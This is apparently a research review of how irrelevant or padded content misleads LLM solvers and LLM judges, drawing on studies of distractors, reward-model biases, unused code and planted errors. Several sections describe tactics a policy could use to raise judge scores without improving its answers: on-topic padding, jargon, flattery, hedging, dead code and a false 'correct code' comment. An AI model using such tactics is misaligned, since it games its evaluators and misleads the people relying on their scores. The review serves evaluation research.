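One problem asks how many meat markets the Arts Campus has. The solver needs three facts: the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. The problem also gives the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus and defines a number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of three other quantities, but the solver needs neither.

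Because the program has the correct path, it can separate two types of error. Path accuracy is the share of solutions that include every required quantity and no others, even if the arithmetic is wrong. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be correct. The gap between them is the share of solutions that use the right quantities but contain a calculation error.

On GSM-DC problems five steps deep, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43 per cent with one distractor to 19 per cent with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 per cent. The models' final answers were right more often than their steps. A model that calculates an unneeded quantity and then ignores it fails the path test but can still reach the correct answer. GSM-DC also does its arithmetic modulo 5, so a random guess has a one-in-five chance of being right.

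Yang and colleagues summarize the growth in errors with a power law. If E is the error rate, m the number of distractors and s the depth, then

E ∝ m^δ(s)

For Grok-3-Beta, the reported exponent δ is 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. An exponent of 0.49 means that doubling the distractors multiplies the error rate by about 1.4. This can't describe the step-accuracy figures above, because Grok's error rate was 57 per cent with one distractor, and multiplying that by 15^0.49 for 15 distractors gives more than 200 per cent. The measured rate of 81 per cent implies an exponent of only about 0.13. Errors clearly increase with more distractors, and faster in deeper problems, but the fitted exponents don't reliably predict error rates.

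The team then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. The table gives its step accuracy after training with different levels of distraction.

| Distractors in training | Test with distractors, up to 15 steps (%) | Test with distractors, 16 to 22 steps (%) | Test without distractors, up to 15 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 |
| Light | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 |
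| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 |
| Heavy | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

Training with heavy distraction more than doubled accuracy on problems with irrelevant facts, provided the problems were of lengths seen in training, and did not lower accuracy on problems without them. It helped much less with longer problems. Training with light distraction lowered accuracy even on problems without irrelevant facts, which is hard to explain. All of these results come from one tiny model.

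On problems with distracting facts, the model trained on clean problems mostly failed by choosing the wrong facts. Its path accuracy was 41 per cent and its step accuracy 36 per cent, so it left the correct path in 59 per cent of cases and miscalculated on the correct path in 5 per cent.

Yang and colleagues also trained a second model to score partial solutions, using examples they had corrupted with irrelevant facts and wrong arithmetic. When this scorer guided the search for solutions, the heavily trained solver's accuracy on the longer problems rose from 18.6 to 24.2 per cent. The scorer is a kind of judge, so this is modest evidence that training on distractors can help with judging too.

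### Passages that offer a wrong answer

In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a single passage distracts a model from a question. Their subject was question answering with retrieval, where a search system finds passages for the model to answer from. They showed the model a question q and a passage p that did not contain the answer, and told it to abstain if the passage didn't help. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

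DE(p) = 1 − P(abstain | q, p)

A model can also fail to abstain because it already knows the answer. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the measure mainly to rank passages for the same question, since prior knowledge should affect those passages' scores about equally.

They then put the correct passage in the prompt beside an irrelevant one. Irrelevant passages with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered the accuracy of the seven models they tested by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and those above 0.8 lowered it by 6 to 11 points. Even the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had its accuracy fall from 81 to 75 per cent.

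One test question was which film features the song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*). Adding a passage about Willie Nelson's other songs in films did not hurt the answer from Falcon-3-3B, a small model. Another passage described the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception. With that passage added, Falcon answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though the correct passage was also in the prompt.

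Among the passages that a model wrote for a study by Amiraz and colleagues, those merely on a related topic were the least distracting, and those that offered a wrong answer with a disclaimer were the most distracting on average. Irrelevant passages that ranked high in a search were also very distracting. The researchers cite earlier work in which related passages lowered accuracy and random ones did not, but their own results suggest that the main problem is passages that supply something that could pass for the answer, rather than relatedness alone.

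The same idea explains much of the maths evidence. The detail about five small kiwis gives the model a number to subtract. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) added related details with nothing to calculate, such as that a woman who eats omelettes is a fitness enthusiast, and GPT-4o lost no accuracy. Related text can even help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a sentence about the language of Russia moved Llama 3.1 8B towards "Spanish" when completing a sentence about the language of Argentina.

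Large amounts of added text can hurt a model's reasoning even when the text is unrelated to the problem. When Chatziveroglou and colleagues filled up to 90 per cent of the available input with unrelated documents, GPT-4o solved 35 fewer of the 56 problems, while the reasoning model o1-preview solved only 2 fewer.

### How far this applies to judging

A solver has to choose which facts to use, while a judge has to check whether claims are true and whether they answer the question. The remark about five small kiwis can mislead a solver into subtracting 5 from the total. A judge with the reference answer, 190, can reject 185 without considering the kiwis' sizes. Without a reference, the judge may have to solve the problem itself, and the remark can mislead it too. A model that subtracts the small kiwis when solving the problem will probably also approve a solution that does.

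The finding about relatedness probably carries over to model judges in a narrower form, which is that related detail does more harm when it supports a wrong answer. In the boiling-point example, a remark that climbers often measure 95 °C at that height should do more harm than a remark about the Eiffel Tower, because it supports the wrong figure. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, on-topic padding did no more harm than the paragraph about macarons, but that padding didn't suggest a wrong answer, so it was more like the weakly distracting passages about a related topic.

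Related details can also help a judge. For example, a true sentence about air pressure could help it notice that 95 °C is wrong. GSM-DC rules out this benefit for a solver because its distractors are designed to be useless.

Adding more material should also make judging harder, but for a different reason. A solver can skip a distractor once it recognizes it, but a judge that must check a whole answer has to check the added claims, even those that are clearly irrelevant. If the criterion covers only the final figure, the judge can skip those claims, so there is no reason to expect the error rates from GSM-DC to apply.

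Training on distractors looks promising for judges but carries a risk that solvers mostly avoid, because a solver still has to use the relevant facts to get the right answer. A judge trained only on harmless additions could learn to disregard all added text, including false claims, which would make it harder to distract but worse at catching errors. Its training data would need harmful additions as well. Amiraz and colleagues saw a mild version of this trade-off. Training Llama 3.1 8B on highly distracting passages, instead of ordinary search results, raised its accuracy on one set from 21 to 32 per cent when the correct passage was missing, but lowered it from 62 to 60 per cent when the correct passage was there.

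The training method also matters. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on data with distractors and tested it with hard negatives. Its average score fell from 24.6 to 16.7 after it was trained to imitate model answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the helpful information raised it to 33.4.

Instructions seem to carry over less well from solving problems to judging answers. Telling Codex it could ignore irrelevant information helped it solve problems, but in tests by Wang and colleagues, warnings had no effect on Llama 3.3 as a judge. The models and tasks differ, so this is only weak evidence. On average, distractors made solvers less accurate, whereas an off-topic sentence made judges more accurate when it led them to rate the worse answer less favorably.

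The abstention measure needs adapting, since a judge normally has to return a verdict. One could take a wrong answer w and some added text c, and measure how much c raises the chance that the judge accepts w:

P(accept | w + c) − P(accept | w)

A test could rank irrelevant additions by how well they hide an error from a judge. Amiraz and colleagues found that the same passages tended to distract all seven of their models. If that is also true of judges, a second judge from another company would tend to miss the same errors as the first.

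GSM-IC, GSM-NoOp and GSM-DC test only whether models can solve problems, not whether they can judge answers. Wang and colleagues come closer to comparing the two. The hiking sentence affected the same five models much more on preference pairs than on factual questions, but those tasks also differed in other ways. A cleaner test would have each model solve the kiwi problem and then grade solutions that reach 190 and 185, with and without the remark about size.

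## On-topic padding that raises scores without improving the answer

A policy has little to gain from writing about pasta, because a strong judge will usually mark the answer down for it. On-topic padding is more promising because it looks like part of the answer, so a judge can more easily mistake it for quality. An answer that wrongly gives 95 °C to the boiling-point question could restate that figure at the end, explain how the Celsius scale works, call boiling "a liquid–vapour phase transition", or add that many factors affect the boiling point, all without correcting the error. A program can likewise be padded with functions that never run.

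### Changing one feature at a time

The easiest way to look for a bias towards padding is to check whether longer answers win more often. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges this way, including leading models from early 2026. It used MT-Bench, a set of answers that people have compared in pairs. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, which suggests that length hardly affects the verdict.

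*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran a controlled test with 50 pairs, each made of an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long with no new facts, so the ideal verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer version minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, but all three had correlations of 0.0025 or less in the study by Norman and colleagues. Long answers in ordinary data can be thorough or rambling, and a correlation doesn't separate the two.

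Soumik's counterfactual test changes one feature of an answer and tries to hold the quality fixed. But a model asked to add jargon may also tidy the grammar or change the tone. To deal with this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite each answer twice, first to exaggerate one feature and then to remove the exaggeration, producing a new base version. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so side effects of rewriting should largely cancel.

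They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair. Let m be 1 if the model prefers the exaggerated version and 0 otherwise, and let h be the same for the majority of the people. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ m

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m − h|

Skew is how often the model picks the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from people's. A model that chose at random would have a miscalibration of about 50 per cent, whatever people preferred.

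### Jargon, vagueness and lists

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, and three general models used as judges. The table shows how often the reward models disagreed with people, and how much the fix described below changed that rate.

| Exaggerated feature | Disagreement with people (%) | Change after the fix (points) |
|---|---|---|
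| Vagueness | over 50 | −22.8 |
| Jargon | over 50 | −17.1 |
| Length | below 44 | −3.4 |
| Flattery | 40.6 | +3.8 |
| Lists | 12.6 | +4.7 |

The limit for length follows from the average of 39.4 per cent over the five features. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models agreed with people less often than random guessing would.

The figure for lists is low because people usually preferred the version with a list, as the models did 89.5 per cent of the time. Soumik found less agreement between models and people on markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Four of five judges preferred answers with this formatting 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two annotators preferred them only 57 per cent. That comparison used just 30 pairs, but it suggests that people's liking for formatting depends on the material.

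The general judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had different weaknesses from the reward models. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version 75 to 85 per cent of the time. People chose it about 50 per cent of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often as people did.

The pairs don't always hold quality fixed. In one example, the short answer states that exercise is good for the heart and reduces stress. The longer version adds new information by specifying at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentioning lower cortisol. The vagueness pairs have the opposite problem, since a vaguer answer is often worse. The judges' disagreement with people is therefore more informative than the skew in their preferences.

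Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 answer pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, people chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54.4 per cent for jargon. On the test pairs, the correlation between a feature and the preferred answer averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The researchers conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. This is plausible for lists, but a 54 to 46 split seems a weak explanation for such a strong preference for jargon. They also describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, but this is true only of the size of the correlations, because the signs are opposite.

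Their fix adds counterexamples to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models to keep preferring the chosen one. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons so that the new data wouldn't differ too much from real use. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

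The fix increased the reward models' disagreement with people on flattery and lists, which the authors attribute to overcorrection. Before the fix, the models favored lists as much as people did and flattery slightly less than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely because in each added pair, the feature appears only in an answer that people had already rejected, which trains a reward model to penalize the feature. To train it to ignore the feature, the chosen answer would need to contain the feature about as often as the rejected one.

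### The preference for concrete detail

In earlier work, *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) studied cases where judges such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 chose the wrong answer. They identified six biases, including concreteness bias, a preference for specific details that Zhou and colleagues also described later. This looks like the opposite of a preference for vagueness. Park's team then assembled 80 test cases by hand. Their own judge had begun to lose accuracy once the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one, so they kept the two answers within that ratio except in the cases about length.

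They also made 8,504 training pairs in which the bad answer contains a serious error but has an appealing style. In one method, GPT-4 wrote a detailed answer to a slightly different question, while a weaker model wrote a plainer answer to the original one. They discarded any pair that two test judges both got right, because it was too easy. Adding the remaining pairs to the training data of a judge built on Llama 3 8B improved its accuracy in every category of the three benchmarks they used.

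The two findings may be compatible. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, a vague answer makes many general claims where the other makes a few specific ones. A judge could score both vague and concrete answers highly because each gives an impression of knowledge. Another possibility is that reward models trained on the Skywork collection learned to score specific answers lower, because the collection includes the OffsetBias pairs, in which the concrete-looking answer is often the wrong one. In that case, a remedy for one bias contributed to another. This is a guess, and probably not the whole explanation, since the general judges favoured vague answers too.

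### Why comparison amplifies small preferences

Tripathi and colleagues measured how much the form of a judge's verdict matters. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to add one feature, and counted how often the rewritten answer won. The figures are averages over four open judge models from the Llama and Qwen families.

| Feature added to the losing answer | Flips when comparing (%) | Flips when scoring (%) |
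|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 35.5 | 9.0 |
| Wordiness | 35.2 | 9.3 |
| Flattery | 34.9 | 9.7 |

Three such different changes had almost the same effect, probably because a rewrite by a capable model makes a weak answer read better, whatever style it adds. There was no plain rewrite for comparison, so the 35 per cent can't be attributed to the features. The difference between comparing answers and scoring them is better supported, since both methods used the same rewritten answers. "Wordiness" is a loose label, because the instructions asked for dense, technical, expert-level prose, which is closer to jargon than to restated points.

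A second experiment helps explain the difference. The team wrote pairs of answers that both followed every formatting instruction, so neither was better. When judges scored the answers individually, the scores tied in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. When the same judges compared the two answers, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let q₁ and q₂ be the quality that the judge perceives in two answers, and let b be a small bonus that it gives the second for padding. A judge that avoids ties chooses the second answer when

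q₂ + b > q₁

When the judge compares two equally good answers, the padding bonus b decides the verdict every time, however small it is. When the judge scores each answer separately in whole numbers, b changes the score only if it pushes the answer past the boundary between two scores. If perceived quality is spread evenly between those boundaries, a bonus of 0.1 on a 1-to-7 scale changes about one score in ten.

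Tripathi and colleagues tested whether scoring seems robust only because it is too coarse to detect anything. They wrote confident-sounding answers that broke one, two or three of the instructions. When judges compared answers, they became much less accurate at preferring the compliant one, especially when the other broke one or two instructions. Their accuracy stayed steady when they scored each answer, so scoring was precise enough to catch the violations. In training, however, fractional scores and GRPO's division by the spread of scores within a group can restore much of the advantage that whole-number scores remove.

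Model rankings are vulnerable in the same way. When the team rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in a more confident tone, those models rose considerably in a comparison-based ranking but much less in a score-based one.

### Programs with code that never runs

The counterfactual method is more reliable for code, because adding a function that the program never calls can't change what the program does. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 beginner competition problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one right and one wrong program for each problem. The judge saw the task and one program, without tests or a reference solution, and had to decide whether the program was correct. The judges included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

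Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges and languages, and changed accuracy by an average of 3.1 points. The team then added more functions to the Python programs and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the table, d′ is a standard measure of how well a judge separates two groups. It is the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates after each is converted to standard deviations on a normal curve, so a higher value means better separation.

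| Unused functions | Right programs accepted (%) | Wrong programs accepted (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7 | 36.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 81.6 | 43.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 82.8 | 39.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 85.0 | 50.3 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 88.2 | 55.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 89.3 | 53.4 | 1.2 |

When six unused functions were added, making the programs about four times as long, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong ones. It also accepted more of the right ones, and d′, a measure of how well the judge tells right programs from wrong ones, shows no trend. The padding seems to have made the judge more lenient without making it much worse at telling them apart. If so, a stricter pass mark could undo much of the effect, which would not be possible if the padding had fully hidden the errors.

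This result comes from one judge and one language, and other judges may react differently. Adding a single unused function made GPT-4o accept fewer Python programs of both kinds. The added functions also came from correct solutions to other problems, so the judge may have responded to how competent the code looked as well as to its length.

Replacing variable names with random 24-letter strings made judges more lenient in 80 per cent of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of wrong Python programs rose from 19 to 31 per cent. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges associate long names with sophistication. Another explanation is that random names make a program harder to follow, and judges accept it when they can't find a fault. A false comment reading "correct code" had a larger effect than either kind of clutter, raising the larger Llama model's acceptance of wrong Python programs from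 17 to 42 per cent.

Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict, but this did little to reduce the effect of padding. Adding one unused function lowered accuracy on incorrect programs by 6.7 points without test cases and by 5.2 points with them. Writing test cases helped more against comments that misdescribed the task. However, it also lowered overall accuracy on programs without any additions from 71.6 to 66.8 per cent, because the judge rejected many more correct programs.

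### When padding does nothing or costs marks

Padding helps an answer win when the judge's bias toward padding outweighs the difference in quality it finds between the answers. Padding should have little effect when the judge can easily identify the better answer, and it should hurt when the judge is biased against length or instructed to reward brevity.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested whether padding a wrong explanation leads model judges to choose it. They wrote roughly 2,100 pairs of explanations in which one contained a planted error, then padded the wrong one to about twice its length. A judge passed only if it chose the right explanation both with and without the padding. Most of the seven judges scored above 90 per cent on most of the study's tests, but on 245 harder items, the best and worst judges were 74 points apart on the padding test.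 Padding explains only part of that gap, because the team had selected those items because the judges had made mistakes on them, and a judge also failed if it chose the wrong explanation without padding.

A reference answer makes the comparison easier still. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) gave four small judges the known answers to university-level and harder questions. Two of the judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5 7B, also wrote the answers to be judged, first in three or four sentences and then with each of three tactics. The first tactic was to write 10 to 15 sentences. The second was to include several possible answers when unsure, such as naming Madrid as Spain's capital but adding that people also mention Barcelona. The third was to put the right answer near the start and a contradictory one near the end. All three tactics mostly lowered the scores.

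However, the lower scores may have been deserved. The models wrote new answers instead of padding the old ones, and for the second tactic they were told that accuracy wasn't necessary. The experiment shows that these tactics rarely raise scores, but not that the judges ignored the extra text.

Hedging, the second tactic, also did better under partial credit than the paper's conclusion implies. Khatore and colleagues write that plain answers did better everywhere except with one judge, Gemma 2 2B, on the hardest question set. But when judges could award any score from 0 to 1 on that set, hedged answers from the weaker of the two answering models scored slightly higher than its plain answers in seven of eight comparisons. This makes sense, because a reply that mentions Madrid and Barcelona partly matches "Madrid". When judges could only mark answers correct or incorrect, hedging turned a rejected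 answer into an accepted one in at most 9 per cent of cases.

Some judges seem to penalize length. On Soumik's expanded answers, Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, so it chose the shorter version more often, but the difference was only six pairs out of 50 and could easily be chance. The evidence from reward models is stronger. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares right and wrong solutions to school maths problems after a model has rewritten one of the two to be two or three times longer.

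| Reward model | Accuracy when the right solution is short (%) | Accuracy when the right solution is long (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |

DeBERTa, an older model, strongly favoured the long solution, while the four newer ones leaned towards the short one. The newer models may not be penalising length alone, since spelling out each step of a wrong solution can also expose the mistake. Still, a policy trained against the AllenAI model would probably learn to write less, even when a fuller explanation would help the reader.

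Grading instructions can also lower the scores of long answers. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt asked for correct, faithful and concise answers. Removing the request for conciseness raised the average score of the same answers by 1.85 points out of 100 with one judge and 1.35 with another. Rewarding brevity may therefore help against padding, but it can also penalize useful detail. Without such an instruction, all five of Soumik's judges could recognize useful length, choosing a complete answer over a copy cut to about 40 per cent of its length in 88 to 100 per cent of cases.

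In other tests, the apparent effect of length is mostly noise. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) had four judges grade exact duplicates and longer rewrites with the same content.

| Material | Expected grade on longer rewrites (%) | Expected grade on exact duplicates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays, scored 1 to 6 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench), yes or no | 76.7 | 68.2 |
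| Security risks (FORTRESS), mostly yes or no | 65.0 | 83.3 |

The judges did even worse on exact duplicates, so the essay result does not show severe length bias. Only the security material suggests that length has a real effect, and that evidence comes from ten samples.

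## Errors that judges miss in fluent, detailed answers

In fault injection, researchers plant one known error in a good answer and check whether the judge's grade falls. Padding studies, by contrast, add text that should not change the grade. In the boiling-point example, researchers would take the answer that explains air pressure, change its figure from 90 °C to 95 °C, and leave every other word alone. If the grade stays the same, the judge has missed the error. The original answer doesn't have to be perfect, because the test only measures the drop. The logical-flaw test by Ye and colleagues was one example of fault injection.

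In *Style over Substance*, an early study of deliberately flawed answers, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare the answers. The evaluators rated answers with factual errors above those that were too short or ungrammatical. This ranking doesn't show whether they missed the false facts or noticed them and penalized them less than bad grammar.

### Which errors go unnoticed

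Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) made the method more systematic in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They had GPT-4-Turbo write long answers to 500 prompts and then damage them in one of 22 ways. Graduate students checked the results and counted a change as an error only if it deserved a lower grade. The final set has 1,884 answers with a planted error and 516 with harmless changes, such as paraphrases.

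GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge. The table shows how often it failed to lower its score in each of three formats: giving only a score, giving a score with an explanation, and giving a score with an explanation while following a general grading rubric.

| Planted error | Missed, score only (%) | Missed, score with explanation (%) | Missed, rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact replaced by its opposite | 57 | 46 | 65 |
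| Wrong name | 67 | 51 | 67 |
| Wrong number | 70 | 59 | 77 |
| New false fact added | 65 | 56 | 74 |
| Key fact removed | 94 | 64 | 99 |
| Wrong calculation | 19 | 23 | 32 |
| Wrong final answer after correct working | 44 | 44 | 49 |

The judge missed more than half of the errors in factual answers even in the best of these formats, although the same model had planted them. It did much better on calculations, which it could check from the text alone.

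The last two rows are closest to the boiling-point case. When GPT-4-Turbo returned only a score, it missed 19 per cent of wrong calculations but 44 per cent of wrong final answers that followed correct working. Correct working contradicts a wrong final answer, just as the true explanation of air pressure contradicts 95 °C, yet the judge often missed the contradiction. The difference may have other causes. A wrong calculation can carry into later steps, which gives the judge several chances to detect it, and a judge that rewards method may treat an error in the last line as minor.

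Sometimes the judge's explanation mentioned the error but the score stayed the same. Doddapaneni and colleagues used another model to search the explanations for such cases. Counting them as detections raised the detection rate only slightly, so the explanations didn't mention most of the errors that left the score unchanged.

### Missed errors and false alarms

The harmless edits can show whether a format helps a judge find more errors or just makes it react more often to any change. The last column of the next table is the share of factual errors GPT-4-Turbo caught minus the share of harmless edits that affected its verdict. This measure is rough, partly because the harmless edits came from all kinds of questions.

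| Format | Factual errors caught (%) | Harmless edits that affected the verdict (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 33 | 17 | 16 |
| Score with explanation | 46 | 29 | 17 |
| Score with rubric | 27 | 4 | 23 |
| Comparison, verdict only | 48 | 7 | 41 |
| Comparison with explanation | 54 | 26 | 28 |
| Comparison with a named criterion and rules | 58 | 28 | 30 |
| Score against a reference answer | 89 | 37 | 52 |

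Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that simple scoring prompts work better than prompts with rubrics because the simple ones miss fewer errors. However, the results on harmless edits favour the rubric. Asking for an explanation without a rubric raised detection, but it also made the judge react to 29 per cent of edits that changed nothing important. With the rubric, the judge caught fewer errors but raised very few false alarms. The rubric used a scale of only 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small deduction. A scale of 1 to 5 improved detection slightly.

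Giving the judge a reference answer helped most, but the figures can mislead because any score below full marks counted as catching an error. Llama 3 70B missed 95 per cent of factual errors without a reference and only 1 per cent with one. However, with the reference it marked down nearly everything, including 87 per cent of the harmless edits.

These judges all date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The pattern across formats is probably more durable. A judge that must rely on its own knowledge of the facts misses many errors that it can find when given the correct text.

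### Claims that go further than the evidence

Chen and colleagues used both kinds of edit to test newer judges, which had to decide whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve performance in this river basin. Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the scope of the claim. Removing "may", or writing that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance, strengthens the claim without changing its scope. Either edit should change the verdict, but moving "in this basin" to the start of the sentence or putting the sentence in bold should not.

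Three annotators labelled 478 sentence pairs. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed on its effect, which left 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that did not. They then chose a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or higher.

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Sensitivity to wider scope | Sensitivity to stronger commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
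| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after about 95 per cent of harmless edits and changed it after only 32 per cent of edits that altered the claim. Even the best judge missed more than two in five of the edits that altered the claim. If the test had used only harmless edits, Llama 4 Scout would have ranked joint first, although it rarely changed its verdict after either kind of edit.

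The judges most often noticed stronger quantifiers, such as "some" changed to "all", and claims extended to a neighbouring field, catching 45 per cent of each. They noticed 24 per cent of added intensifiers and 21 per cent of missing hedges. Harmless edits changed their verdicts in only 3 to 8 per cent of cases, so the judges did respond to missing hedges, though not often.

Random variation explains little of Claude Haiku's lead. When it graded the same sentence again, it repeated its own grade only 41 per cent of the time. But such noise should affect both kinds of edit about equally, and harmless edits changed its verdict in 8 per cent of cases. Coarse grading may explain more of the lowest scores. GLM-4.7-Flash used so few distinct grades that the researchers had only two usable cut-offs for it, so a slight change in its assessment might not have shown.

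All seven models are fairly lightweight, and the leading models may well do better. The paper also calls for caution because its abstract reports a finding on how the two kinds of overclaim respond to a demand for accuracy, but according to the main text, the researchers had not yet run that experiment. This discrepancy doesn't affect the figures above.

Chen and colleagues' invariance of 0.945 covers harmless edits to formatting, tone and word order but not added detail, which is the most important omission for the question of masked errors. They had planned two more types of harmless edit that add words, but dropped both. In the first batch, the model that wrote the edits kept inserting phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. A filter removed those phrases, but the annotators still disagreed. One of them thought that naming something more precisely changes what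 the sentence claims, as when "aerosols" becomes "aerosols, the artificially designed particles".

The judges also saw single sentences with their evidence, without a long answer around them. Judges may therefore miss many errors in detailed answers for reasons unrelated to the detail. A judge that overlooks a missing "may" in a single sentence will probably overlook it in an essay too.

### A legal exam that every model failed

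Planted errors tend to be small, but models made some very large errors of their own in a Polish legal exam. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models in the 2025 qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. For the written part, each model drafted a judgment on a case. The official committee marked the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the committee's criteria and the correct solution.

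| Model that wrote the draft | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, committee (out of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50 out of 100. The committee found citations of articles that don't exist, misapplied provisions and a legal problem that GPT-4.1 had invented. It gave all three drafts zero out of 30 for their use of the law, while GPT-4o gave them 28. The language scores were much closer, with the committee giving GPT-4.1 and Claude 7 out of 10 each and GPT-4o giving them 8.

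Karp and colleagues conclude that the automated examiner, GPT-4o, overvalued style and length. The scores for Bielik, a small Polish model, make that explanation doubtful. The committee called Bielik's draft so concise that it was incomprehensible and gave it 3 out of 10 for language. GPT-4o still gave it 85 points, only 5 fewer than Claude's draft of more than 3,500 words. If the marks had depended mainly on length and polish, Bielik should have scored far lower. General leniency explains the scores at least as well.

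This evidence comes from one older judge and three answers, and the committee knew that models had written the answers. Even so, prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points, because the drafts cited non-existent law.

The correct solution helped GPT-4o very little, whereas a reference answer had helped GPT-4-Turbo a lot with planted errors, probably because the two references were so different. In the work by Doddapaneni and colleagues, the reference was the original answer, so the judge could find the error by looking for where two nearly identical texts differed. The Polish solution was a list of points, such as the right appeal fee and who should pay the costs. To use it, GPT-4o had to find each point in a long judgment and then assess the legal reasoning behind it.

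### When the judge has a narrower task

Judges can do far better when they only have to check whether an answer contains a specific statement. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, and included a random selection of those claims in each answer. Zhu replaced a missing claim 65 per cent of the time with a related sentence that made a different point, and otherwise left a gap. Because Zhu assembled the answers, the study had the correct mark for every claim in advance.

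Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable marks for 180 answers, and 4.72 per cent of its 1,800 verdicts were wrong. Nearly all the errors were in the answers' favour. The judge accepted 10.4 per cent of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that were present, so the average answer received credit for about half a claim that it didn't contain. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few unclear lines might remove a good share of the errors.

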